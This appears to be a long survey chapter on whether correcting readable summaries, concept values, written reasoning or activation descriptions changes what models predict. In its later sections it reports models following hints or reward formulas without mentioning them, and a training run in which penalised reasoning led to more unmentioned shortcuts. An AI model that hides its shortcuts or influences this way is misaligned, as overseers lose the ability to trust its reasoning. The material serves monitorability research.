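The researchers think the encoder used the facts to interpret patterns in the answers. The other system probably learned so little because the misconceptions were already in the summary, so the encoder could earn its reward without finding them.

The experiment shows that facts given to the encoder make better training material. Neither system had such facts when it was tested, so the experiment doesn't show where a teacher today should put a fact about one student. Giving the fact to the encoder might improve other sentences too, but it might change sentences the teacher has already checked, or the encoder might leave the fact out.

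### Sentences about photographs

Other researchers have replaced concept lists with text in image classifiers. Yamaguchi and Nishida (2024), in *Explanation Bottleneck Models*, train a model to write a sentence about a photograph and then classify the photograph. When they trained it only to classify correctly, the text stopped making sense. For a photograph of a lynx, the model wrote "when" over and over. They prevent this by penalising text that differs from what the original captioning model would write. On ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, accuracy was 66.6% with the broken text and 67.8% with readable text, so the problem would have been hard to detect from accuracy alone.

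The main version of their classifier also sees the photograph, which limits what an edit can do. On the bird photographs, it was 81.0% accurate with its own sentences, 82.2% with descriptions written by people, and 44.4% with random words. The text matters, but 44.4% is far above chance for 200 species, so much of the information reaches the classifier directly from the image. A person can therefore correct a wrong sentence without changing the answer, as with the side channel that Koh and colleagues warned about. Yamaguchi and Nishida also built versions that classify from text alone. With a small captioning model, accuracy on ImageNet was 18.3%, but with a larger one it reached 73.7%, nearly the same as with the image. They did not test edits on these versions.

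In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) never give the classifier the image. A vision-and-language model writes several captions for each photograph, usually five. A program removes the names of classes and broader groups from the captions, so that they can't name the species. A separately trained text classifier then scores each caption and averages the scores. It identified 76.9% of the birds.

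To test edits, they took photographs from the 20 classes that the classifier most often got wrong and added one phrase to every caption.

| Photographs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 60.6% | 72.8% | 12.2 |
| Everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-100) | 62.3% | 75.2% | 13.0 |
| Birds | 41.7% | 55.5% | 13.8 |

However, the researchers used the true class to choose the phrase. They picked the one that had most strongly pushed the classifier towards that class on training images, and did not check that it was true of the photograph being classified. The edit therefore gave away part of the answer, as oracle edits with species-level labels do. Even with this help, the classifier still got 44.5% of these bird photographs wrong. An editor who knows only what the photograph shows would probably gain less. Averaging is another difficulty, because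 correcting one caption of five leaves four that may repeat the mistake.

### Profiles edited by the people they describe

A teacher has to infer what a student knows, whereas people usually know what they like to read. *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that describes a researcher's interests in short phrases and uses them to recommend papers. The profile is an open list, so users can delete, rename or add phrases in their own words.

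The system assigns sentences from the user's papers to the phrases they fit best, then represents each phrase by a weighted average of its sentences. Renaming a phrase changes which sentences belong to it, which changes the recommendations. These averages carry far more information than the phrases alone. In one test on papers the system had not seen in training, removing them lowered a ranking score from 29 to 13 out of 100.

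Twenty computer science researchers tried the system, each starting from a profile based on 20 to 25 papers. They judged about 74% of the phrases in their profiles correct and not redundant. On average, they deleted 5.15 phrases and added 1.25. They then received a first list of recommendations, which they could refine by selecting phrases to focus on or exclude, or by editing the profile again. Refining raised the score for the top five recommendations from 50.9 to 74.8 out of 100.

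This appears to be the study behind the gains of 20% to 47% that Furby and colleagues cite in favour of editing. But participants had corrected their profiles before they saw the first list, so those corrections are already reflected in the 50.9. The later gain came mostly from selecting phrases, which each person did about seven times, while adding fewer than one new phrase on average. People were mainly telling the system what they wanted at that moment, and the study doesn't measure how much fixing the wrong phrases helped.

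Mysore and colleagues also tested a simpler system, in which users could only choose which of their starting papers to use. Its score rose from 48.3 to 67.5, and the difference in gain between the two systems was not statistically significant.

Even the person a profile describes may not be a good judge of how well it works. *SciNUP* (2025), a paper on recommending scientific literature, cites a study of music listeners that found only a weak correlation between how well a written profile seemed to represent them and how well it worked for recommending music.

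### What prose gains and loses

Prose can include facts that the developers never planned for, and it can also state exceptions, such as that a student gets subtraction wrong only when the result is negative. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) similarly argues that, for recommenders, text is closer than a set of tags to how people describe their preferences.

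But an omission is harder to notice in prose than in a fixed list. A list with an entry for carrying would prompt the teacher to check that skill. If a paragraph doesn't mention carrying, she can't tell whether the student carries correctly, the record had too few examples, or the encoder missed the pattern.

A written summary can also be vague. "Occasionally missed" could mean one answer in ten or one in three, and the predictor may interpret it differently from the teacher. A concept list clearly distinguishes 0.1 from 0.3, although either number can be wrong or badly calibrated.

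When a language model predicts from prose, the effect of a new sentence can also depend on the question, the wording and the rest of the summary. Adding "forgets to carry" should lower the predicted chance of success on 8 + 5 and leave the prediction for 12 + 3 unchanged. The teacher can check this only by running both questions before and after the edit. In the invented knee model, by contrast, each concept has a fixed weight, so changing spurs from 0 to 1 adds 3 to the score for every patient. *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) also uses fixed weights to classify text. A language model finds the concepts and assigns their values, and a linear layer combines them.

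Such edits can still work predictably on average. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) tested written profiles for recommending clothes, film trailers and music, and found that edits moved the recommendations in the intended direction. Adding a statement that the user disliked something could also suppress recommendations of it. But a teacher deciding whether one student is ready for the next topic also cares how much an edit changes the prediction.

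Finally, an edit can contradict a sentence the editor left alone. Suppose the teacher adds that student 1474 subtracts correctly when the result is positive, but doesn't delete "Subtraction is a weakness". The predictor receives both statements, with no rule for which to follow. In a concept list, the new value replaces the old one, although related entries can still conflict.

*CLEAR* (2026), a paper on a recommender already in use, partly addresses this problem by giving a user's explicit edits lasting priority over the interests the system infers. That makes sense when the editor is the authority on the subject, but permanent priority would be riskier in a classroom because a teacher's note can be mistaken or go out of date as the student learns.

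A system can also combine the two forms. In *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models*, a model describes visual concepts in text, and a simpler program then extracts concept values from the text and uses them to classify the image. An editor who corrects those values knows exactly which entries the classifier will receive, but again cannot add a fact that the list leaves out.

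## Clinical triage: editing concepts inside a language model

Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, has 33,732 named concepts built in, and an editor can change their values while the model writes its answer. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), Basu, Patel and colleagues tested whether such edits could help when the model overlooked a medical hazard. The edits corrected some missed hazards but spoiled more detections that had been correct, and editing random concepts worked about as well.

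### From concepts to words

A language model gives each candidate next word a score, and a higher score makes the word more likely. The model's developers, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, designed Steerling so that this score is a plain sum:

word score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each named concept contributes its value, between 0 and 1, times a fixed weight for that word. The unnamed concepts work the same way, but the model learned them without labels, and there are about three for every named one. The remainder is whatever the concepts don't capture.

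In an invented example, the concept "severe allergic reaction" has a value of 0.05 and a weight of 2 for the word "urgent", so it adds 0.1 to that word's score. Setting the concept to 1 adds another 1.9. If everything else favours the word "routine" by 3 points, the chance of "urgent" rather than "routine" rises from about 5% to 27%. The edit changes the score exactly as calculated, but the model will probably still write "routine". The unnamed concepts and the remainder are side channels of the kind Koh and colleagues warned about.

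Madsen and colleagues took several steps to make the named concepts matter. For part of the training they replaced the model's concept values with the labelled ones, which discourages leakage. They also penalised overlap between named and unnamed concepts and randomly switched off the remainder. In the trained model, concepts accounted for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to a word's score. But this figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it could be high even if the named ones contributed very little.

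The concept list also wasn't written for medicine. A language model tagged millions of text passages, and software grouped the tags into concepts. By the developers' count, only about 8% of the 33,732 concepts, or roughly 2,700, are medical, although Basu and colleagues describe them all as medical.

### Four hundred patient messages

Half of the 400 test cases were vignettes written by a physician, and 132 of these contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or a child's overdose. The other half were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and only 12 of these contained a hazard. Three physicians decided which cases were hazardous. The model's task was to identify any hazard and recommend what to do about it. Its answer counted as a detection if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

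Before any edits, Steerling flagged 51 of the 144 hazards (35%) and 78 of the 256 harmless cases (30%), so it barely distinguished the two.

For each case, Basu and colleagues used the other cases to pick the 20 concepts whose average values differed most between detected and missed hazards. They then set all 20 either to the same value, from 0 to 1, or to values typical of detected hazards. They report results for the 132 hazards in the physician's vignettes. The unedited model had detected 47 of these and missed 85.

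| Edit | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hazard-linked concepts set to 0 | 17 | 25 |
| The same kind of concepts set to the high end of their range in detected hazards | 19 | 24 |
| 20 random concepts set to 0 | 26 | 29 |

Switching off the hazard-linked concepts left the model with 39 detections instead of 47. Switching off random ones left it with 44.

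Basu and colleagues attribute the failure to the concept values, 99.92% of which were below 0.01 across all cases. The hazard-linked concepts averaged 0.053 in detected hazards and 0.051 in missed ones. They conclude that the named concepts contribute almost nothing to the model's internal state and that other pathways largely determine the answer.

The near-zero values are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A short message involves few of the 33,732 concepts, and 0.08% of the list is about 27 concepts per case. Madsen and colleagues designed the final model to use only the 32 strongest named concepts at each position in the text, so nearly all the others are meant to have no effect. The small difference between 0.053 and 0.051 is more informative, because the concept values barely distinguished the hazards the model caught from those it missed.

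### Edits or chance?

The result for random concepts suggests another explanation. A typical concept had a value of about 0.00001, so setting 20 random ones to 0 changes almost nothing. If the model uses only its 32 strongest concepts, this edit usually changes nothing. Yet 55 of the 132 answers switched between "detected" and "missed".

Chance is the most likely cause. Basu and colleagues generated the unedited answers with a setting that picks each word partly at random, and they mention turning this off only for two of their other methods. If every hazard had an independent 36% chance of being flagged each time, about 30 of the 85 missed hazards would become detections and about 30 of the 47 detections would be lost. With the random edits, 26 missed hazards became detections and 29 detections were lost. They don't report asking the same question twice without an edit, which would have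 measured this variation directly. The study found no benefit from editing the concepts, but so many chance changes could have hidden a modest one.

The scoring adds more noise. The phrase list matched "call your doctor" but not "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a broader list, Steerling's detection rate rose from 35% to 43%. Basu and colleagues argue that the narrow list affected edited and unedited answers equally, so it doesn't bias the comparison. But with the narrow list, an edit could count as a correction just because it changed the wording of an answer that was already right. Also, 21 of the 132 hazards concerned privacy, where a good answer might not mention a doctor or an emergency.

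The model was also poorly suited to the task. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B as a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Basu and colleagues tested this release, which had very little triage judgement for an edit to improve. By June 2026, the company's platform was running a later, instruction-trained version, which Plant and Guo (2026) announced in *Introducing Clarity*.

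### What a clinician would have done differently

Suppose a pregnant patient asks about a medicine that is unsafe in pregnancy. A clinician who saw that the pregnancy concept was off would turn it on and leave the accurate entries alone. In the study, a statistical rule chose which concepts to edit, and nobody read the case to decide which were wrong. The rule ranked concepts by the size of the difference, regardless of direction, so some of the 20 may have been more active in the missed hazards. The fixed-value edits still set all 20 to the same number.

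The cases had no recorded true values for the concepts, so these were not oracle edits either. The best fixed setting for the hazard-linked concepts was 0, which switches them off, but a clinician who had spotted an overlooked hazard would want to do the opposite. Setting them to 1 comes closer to that, but 1 is about 1.6 times the highest value any concept reached in the data, so the model may have handled it badly.

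The study is good evidence that giving concepts readable names does not make a model correctable, and that this automatic procedure does not repair Steerling's triage. It leaves open whether an expert could do better by correcting false entries. The expert would first have to find them among tens of thousands of entries, most of which are unrelated to the patient.

### Readable information and usable information

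Basu and colleagues tried three other methods on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a model of similar size from Alibaba that does follow instructions. The model had detected 65 of the 144 hazards.

Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, the tool De Santis and colleagues used to find concepts for images, and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. Setting the 20 most strongly associated features to their usual level in detected hazards changed no answers. Basu and colleagues think later layers of the network compensated for the change. But doubling the strength of the edit had no effect either, nor did changing random features, so the edits may have been too weak or never reached the output.

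The remaining methods add a fixed pattern, the average difference between detected and missed hazards, to the model's activations. At one layer, the strongest version corrected 16 missed hazards and lost 5 detections. At the next layer, a version twice as strong corrected 19 and lost 4. At half that strength, the second method still had a net gain of 10 detections, but at a tenth of it neither method had any. The researchers computed the patterns from the same cases they tested them on and don't report how many harmless messages the edited model flagged, so these results may be too favourable. The patterns also have no readable meaning, so an expert can't compare them with a patient's case.

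Basu and colleagues contrast these results with how much information they could read from the activations. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, scored a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time, but Qwen's answers flagged only 45% of the hazards. They call this difference of 53 percentage points a "knowledge-action gap."

That figure is the difference between two different kinds of measurement. Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly, while Qwen answered 70% correctly. The broader phrase list would probably narrow the gap further, because it raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%.

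The probe's task was also easier than it seems, because most of the hazards came from the physician's vignettes and most of the harmless cases from real messages. A classifier that labelled every vignette hazardous and every real message harmless would be right in 80% of cases. The probe was already 95.5% accurate at the first layer, where the network has done little processing. Much of what it detected may therefore have been the wording of the messages rather than a medical judgement that the model had formed but not used.

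Madsen and colleagues argue more generally that a probe shows information can be decoded from a model, not that the model uses it. An editor needs information that the model uses. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person, instead of changing the model's answer from inside. They also argue that regulators, including those applying the EU AI Act, should ask for evidence that people can correct errors with such tools.

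### The developers' own edits

Madsen and colleagues tested edits on 72 randomly chosen concepts. They gave the model a fixed opening and tried to make it write about each concept. A language model then rated the text from 0 to 2, separately for how strongly the concept appeared and for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either one is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
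|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, no edit | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Early version, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Early version, concept edited | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Later version, concept edited | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

In the early version, edits brought out the concept but made the writing worse, and about a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the edit. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of such edits in training. They then added short training phases in which they edited concepts and rewarded the model for activating the edited concept and using words typical of it. In a separate comparison, these phases raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19 without reducing general ability. Even so, edits to the later version did no better than describing the concept in the early version's prompt.

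The triage edits probably didn't fail for lack of this training. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the released model was trained on 1.35 trillion words and word pieces, the same total as the later version in the table. But the two teams edited the model differently. Basu and colleagues overwrote the concept's value. Madsen and colleagues added the concept's pattern to the model's activations over several layers before the model computes the concept values, so their edits could also affect the unnamed concepts and the remainder.

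Madsen and colleagues also did not test whether edits correct wrong answers. Making a model write about allergies is easier than making it recognise that a particular patient is having a dangerous reaction. The researchers found that instruction training raised the measured overlap between named and unnamed concepts from 1.5 to 2.9, so information that an editor corrects in a named concept may be more likely to remain uncorrected in an unnamed one.

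### Moving the summary outside the language model

A simpler design uses the language model only to fill in a form. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) describes one such system, ClaMPAPP, for children with suspected appendicitis. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, extracts up to 36 items from a note, such as temperature, white-cell count and the diameter of the appendix on ultrasound. A program deletes impossible values, such as a temperature above 42 °C. XGBoost, a conventional method that combines many small decision trees, then predicts appendicitis from the remaining values.

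XGBoost does not take the note as input, so information in the note cannot bypass the entries and counteract a correction. The clinician also has a few dozen familiar entries to check instead of 33,732. But as with any fixed list, a finding that has no entry is left out of the prediction.

Bateni and Abdolali trained XGBoost on data from 580 children at a hospital in Regensburg, Germany. They tested the system on other children from that hospital and on 301 from Düsseldorf. The last row below shows XGBoost's results with the hospitals' original values instead of the extracted ones, which is close to an oracle edit of every entry.

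| | Regensburg: missed (of 86) | Regensburg: false alarms (of 116) | Düsseldorf: missed (of 230) | Düsseldorf: false alarms (of 71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaMPAPP | 2 | 28 | 15 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 21 | 47 | 57 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 17 | 34 | 78 | 10 |
| XGBoost with original values | 1 (of 85) | 20 (of 115) | 19 | 38 |

ClaMPAPP missed far fewer cases than the same language model working alone, and fewer than GPT-5.5, a much larger OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones. The Regensburg comparison gave ClaMPAPP an advantage because its predictor was trained on data from that hospital's patients. In Düsseldorf it still missed the fewest cases but raised false alarms for 43 of the 71 children without appendicitis. Its accuracy there was 81%, while answering "appendicitis" every time would have given 76%. The Düsseldorf counts are also identical to the ones Bateni and Abdolali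 report for LightGBM, a rival predictor, when given the original values, so there may be a mix-up.

The last row shows how much an editor could gain. In Regensburg, using the original values reduced false alarms from 28 to 20, so correcting extraction errors would probably help. In Düsseldorf, XGBoost still raised 38 false alarms with the original values. Most of the errors there came from the predictor, and a clinician can't fix those by entering accurate findings.

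Extraction would probably produce more errors on real notes. Both hospitals supplied tables, so Bateni and Abdolali had Llama turn the tables into notes before extracting the values again. These notes lacked the abbreviations, typing errors and copied passages of real records. The list of items also includes length of hospital stay, which nobody knows when a child arrives, so its inclusion could have made the predictions look better than they would be in an emergency department.

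The automatic check catches only impossible values. It accepts any white-cell count from 3 to 50 billion per litre, so it would miss the error if the model extracted 8 instead of 18. A clinician with the laboratory report could catch it. ClaMPAPP shows the extracted values alongside the predicted risk, but Bateni and Abdolali did not test whether clinicians would spot and correct such errors.

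## Editing a model's written reasoning and text descriptions of its internal state

A general-purpose language model has no form like ClaMPAPP's for a clinician to correct, but it does produce text that looks like a summary of its thinking. Before answering a hard question, it usually writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought. Researchers have also trained models to describe another model's activations in ordinary English. A person can edit either text. With the written summaries of students, the answer depended on the text alone, but here it does not, so a correction may have no effect.

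### Why correcting a step may not change the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes each one from all the text before it. Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pencils and sells 20 pencils, and a model has to work out how many are left. It writes "12 × 8 = 86". If a teacher stops it there, corrects 86 to 96 and lets it continue, it will probably write "96 − 20 = 76", because the text before it now contains the right number. If she waits until it has finished, she also has to delete everything after the mistake, or the text will still contain "86 − 20 = 66".

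But the question is part of the text too, so the model can redo the multiplication. It may also have computed an answer in its activations while reading the question, before writing any reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked an arithmetic question whose answer was 491 and told the model to use a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The researchers traced which internal features had contributed to the answer and found that features for "ends in 91" were already active while the model read the question. These features influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

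The tool's result was not part of the chain of thought, but an edited step reaches the model in the same way, as text supplied by someone else. The model's own calculation was right in this case, but if it had been wrong and the supplied number right, the same mechanism could have cancelled the correction.

### What happens when researchers alter the reasoning

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and the answers often stayed the same. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, take this as evidence that the answers did not depend on the written steps. But a model might instead spot an inserted mistake and correct it, in which case it did use the text.

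Current reasoning models, which are trained to write long solutions before answering, often check their work. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) prints part of a solution that Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote for a competition geometry problem. The model calculates an area of 624, finds that the problem gives it as 288, and concludes that its coordinates must be wrong. It then reaches the right answer. If an experimenter had inserted the 624, the final answer would have looked unaffected, even though the model had responded to the inserted number.

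Vitenko also tested stopping the reasoning early. On 387 questions, the same model reasoned until it gave the same answer at four paragraph breaks in a row. Returning that answer immediately lowered accuracy by 13.7 percentage points compared with letting the model continue. Ending the reasoning but letting the model write out a final solution lowered it by 3.9 points. Reasoning after an answer appears settled therefore still corrects some mistakes.

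Most individual checks, however, don't affect whether the answer is right. Vitenko looked at passages of doubt, which typically open with a word such as "Wait", in 1,000 other solutions. Only 1.8% of them turned a wrong answer into a right one. In 41% the answer was right before and after, and in most of the rest it stayed wrong. An editor who deletes a passage that looks like needless repetition will usually do no harm, but will occasionally delete a necessary correction.

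Banning the words that open these passages is a cruder edit. It shortened the model's output by 30.5% on 400 questions but lowered accuracy by about 5 points. In one example, the model checked its work in Chinese instead.

All these alterations were automatic, so, like oracle edits, they don't show whether a person reading several pages of reasoning would find the faulty step.

### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

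Sometimes the written reasoning has no faulty step to find. Šekrst and Geld cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe similar behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100, while the system's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but almost always gave an even one when the formula was present, and it never mentioned the reward.

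Changing the prompt can reveal such an influence, while reading the reasoning more closely would not. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the model Qwen3-8B sets of 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the right option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading hint and asked again. If the answer changed, they counted the hint as the cause. An editor who suspects a hint can likewise delete it from the prompt and rerun the model instead of correcting the reasoning.

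### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Scoring a model's written reasoning during training, to make it more open or stop it reasoning badly, can make it less open about the shortcuts it takes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

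Because such a penalty depends only on the text, a model can avoid it either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. If the text were the predictor's only input, leaving out the shortcut would at least make it harder to use. But a model that writes a chain of thought also has its activations, which can carry the plan whether or not the model writes it down. Google gives the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

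Correcting one step in one answer doesn't carry this risk, because it doesn't train the model. The risk arises if a developer collects many corrections and uses them to train the model to produce reasoning that people leave unedited. The reasoning could then look better to editors while the decisions stay the same. Google's figures come from a single training run and don't show how often this would happen, but they show that cleaner text is poor evidence of a better decision.

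Written reasoning may also become less informative without any such penalty. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. These changes make reading the activations directly more attractive.

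### Turning activations into words and back

A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, consists of two models, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations at one token, taken from a single layer about two thirds of the way through the network, and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

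loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the original list of activations, z is the description, and R(z) is the reconstruction of h from z. The usual score, the fraction of variance explained, is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always predicting the average activations and 1 if it rebuilds h perfectly. Anthropic's autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This loss doesn't require readable English, so the two models could develop a private code, much as a concept's value can leak information that its name doesn't describe. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries of text and then penalised the verbaliser for straying far from that style. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning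 of the words.

The arrangement resembles a concept bottleneck model, with a readable summary between two networks. But the model under study does not use the description to produce its answer, so an edit affects the answer only if a researcher converts the edited words back into numbers and adds them to the model's activations.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues demonstrated this with a rhyme. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and let it write the next one, which ended in "rabbit". The description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout that description, along with related words such as "carrot", which became "cheese". The reconstructor then turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference, d, to the model's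 own activations:

new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × d / ‖d‖

The number α sets the strength of the edit relative to the size of h. In an invented example with only two activations, h is (6, 8), which has length 10. The reconstructor turns the original description into (5, 8) and the edited one into (8, 4), so d is (3, −4), with length 5. With α = 0.25, the edit adds 0.25 × 10 × (0.6, −0.8) = (1.5, −2), and the new activations are (7.5, 6).

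Adding the difference preserves any information in the activations that the description failed to capture. Replacing the activations with the reconstructor's version would have removed it. But some of that information may work against the edit, as information in an unnamed side channel does in a concept bottleneck model.

With a strong enough edit, the model stopped ending the line in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

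In the odd-number experiment, the researchers edited descriptions to state that even numbers were penalised rather than rewarded. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme experiment, because the edit did not contain the answer. Adding a pattern for "mouse" might simply make that word more likely, whereas "penalised" has to affect the choice of number indirectly.

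### Correcting a description that is wrong about the model

A false statement in a description of activations has no effect on the answer until someone edits it, whereas a false entry for spurs in the knee model affects the grade. This is a problem for an editor who wants to use these descriptions for corrections, because if a description wrongly reports that the model is planning to write "rabbit", changing the word to "mouse" would push the model away from a plan it never had.

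The editor therefore needs to know whether the description is wrong about the model or accurately describes the model's own mistake, because only the model's mistake calls for an edit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions contain false claims about the input text at a substantial rate. One description named a particular Korean chronicle as a source, although the text, which was about Korean historical records, did not mention it. A reader can catch such an error by checking the text, but has no similar way to check a claim about the model's reasoning.

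The researchers therefore pay more attention to themes than to details, and give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. They also look for separate evidence. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The team then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language, which confirmed that the descriptions had pointed to a real fault.

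### Steering a whole solution with edited descriptions

The rhyme and the odd number each needed a change at a single token. Vitenko's system, VERS, uses edited descriptions throughout a solution to try to remove unnecessary checks from a model's reasoning. Vitenko trained a small autoencoder on Qwen3-1.7B and applied it to one correct solution, at 35 paragraph breaks where the model was about to express doubt. The last paragraph of each description predicts what the model will write next. Vitenko replaced that paragraph with a standard sentence predicting that the solution would simply continue, for example with "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows."

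A test of single edits showed that they could work as intended. Vitenko edited the description at one paragraph break, made a small change to the activations there, and recorded how often the next paragraph began with doubt:

| Change at the paragraph break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a paragraph starting with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edited to predict doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
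| Edited to predict continuing | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random change of the same size | 6.5% | 94.1% |

For the full system, Vitenko averaged the changes from the 35 edits into one fixed pattern and added it at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens. The pattern also worked on larger models once converted to fit them. The table shows how much text it saved and how accuracy changed.

| Model and questions | Accuracy without VERS | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
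|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, school word problems | 90.3% | 45.8% | −0.8 |
| 1.7B, harder mathematics | 91.2% | 31.3% | −3.1 |
| 1.7B, competition problems | 50.0% | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| 8B, competition problems | 72.7% | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| 30B, competition problems | 76.6% | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| 235B, competition problems | 83.4% | 22.5% | −5.6 |

The savings are large and the loss is small on school problems, but just telling the model to solve the problem concisely saved 34.9% with almost no loss. Guide Labs' developers similarly found that editing a concept in Steerling worked no better than describing it in the prompt.

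The losses on competition problems probably come from removing checks that the model needed, though Vitenko's tests don't rule out other effects of the added pattern. Vitenko tried two ways to spare the useful checks. The first built the pattern only from checks that had changed nothing, but the result was almost the same pattern. The second used a probe to predict when a useful check was about to begin, and left the pattern out at those points. The probe ranked a break before a useful check above another break 84% of the time, but leaving the pattern out at the breaks it picked preserved no more accuracy than leaving it out at the same share of breaks chosen at random. As with the triage model, researchers could read information from the activations but could not use it to correct the answer any better.

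### The edit that did not work in reverse

Vitenko also tried to make the model check its work more by editing the descriptions at the same 35 breaks to say that a sentence such as "Wait, let me double-check that" would come next. The averaged pattern made solutions 3% to 15% longer, depending on its strength, but did not measurably increase the number of paragraphs expressing doubt.

Subtracting the original "continue" pattern did have that effect. Even at a quarter of full strength, it raised the average number of doubting paragraphs per solution from 28.7 to 53.2, without a clear change in accuracy. At full strength, more than half of the solutions reached the length limit.

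So the model could be pushed towards doubt, but editing the description to express doubt did not do it. One likely reason is that Vitenko took all 35 descriptions from points where the model was already about to doubt, so the edit added little. The single edits in the earlier table fit this explanation, since those predicting doubt had an effect only before ordinary paragraphs. The two averaged patterns were also nearly at right angles, although a reader would take "continue" and "double-check" for opposites, so reversing the meaning of a sentence may not reverse its effect on the model.

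It is also unclear how much the descriptions contributed. Vitenko did not test whether the reconstructor could have produced an equally good pattern from hand-written sentences, without a description of the model's activations. If it could, VERS would be a way to instruct a model through its activations rather than a way to correct an account of its thinking.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

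Anthropic's plain-language introduction to the method, *natural language autoencoders*, describes an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld objected to training the autoencoders by this standard, arguing that a description can meet it by identifying the activations without explaining what they do.

They imagine a description that makes two claims, that a state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that the model is choosing to deliver bad news more gently. If the first claim is enough to reconstruct the activations, the second adds nothing to the score. The second claim could then be false without lowering the score, unless its wording changed the activations the reconstructor produced.

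A similar system that Chalnev developed independently provides some evidence for this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the system's descriptions picked out the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple classifiers trained on the activations were better at sorting them into categories than the system that wrote the descriptions. Chalnev took the high figure mainly as a sign that the round trip from activations to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

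Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which might suggest that training rewards truth. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards being close rather than right. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training. The deleted claims were all about the input text, so the test did not cover claims about the model's reasoning.

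The edits answer the objection better, because they change the model's state and test whether its output changes as predicted. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edits show a causal connection, but not that the description of the state is correct. The activations in the odd-number experiment might represent a belief about rewards, the instructions in the prompt, or a tendency towards certain answers, and the edit could have had the same result in each case. This uncertainty is a serious problem for an editor who relies on the description to decide what needs correcting, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants a different answer.

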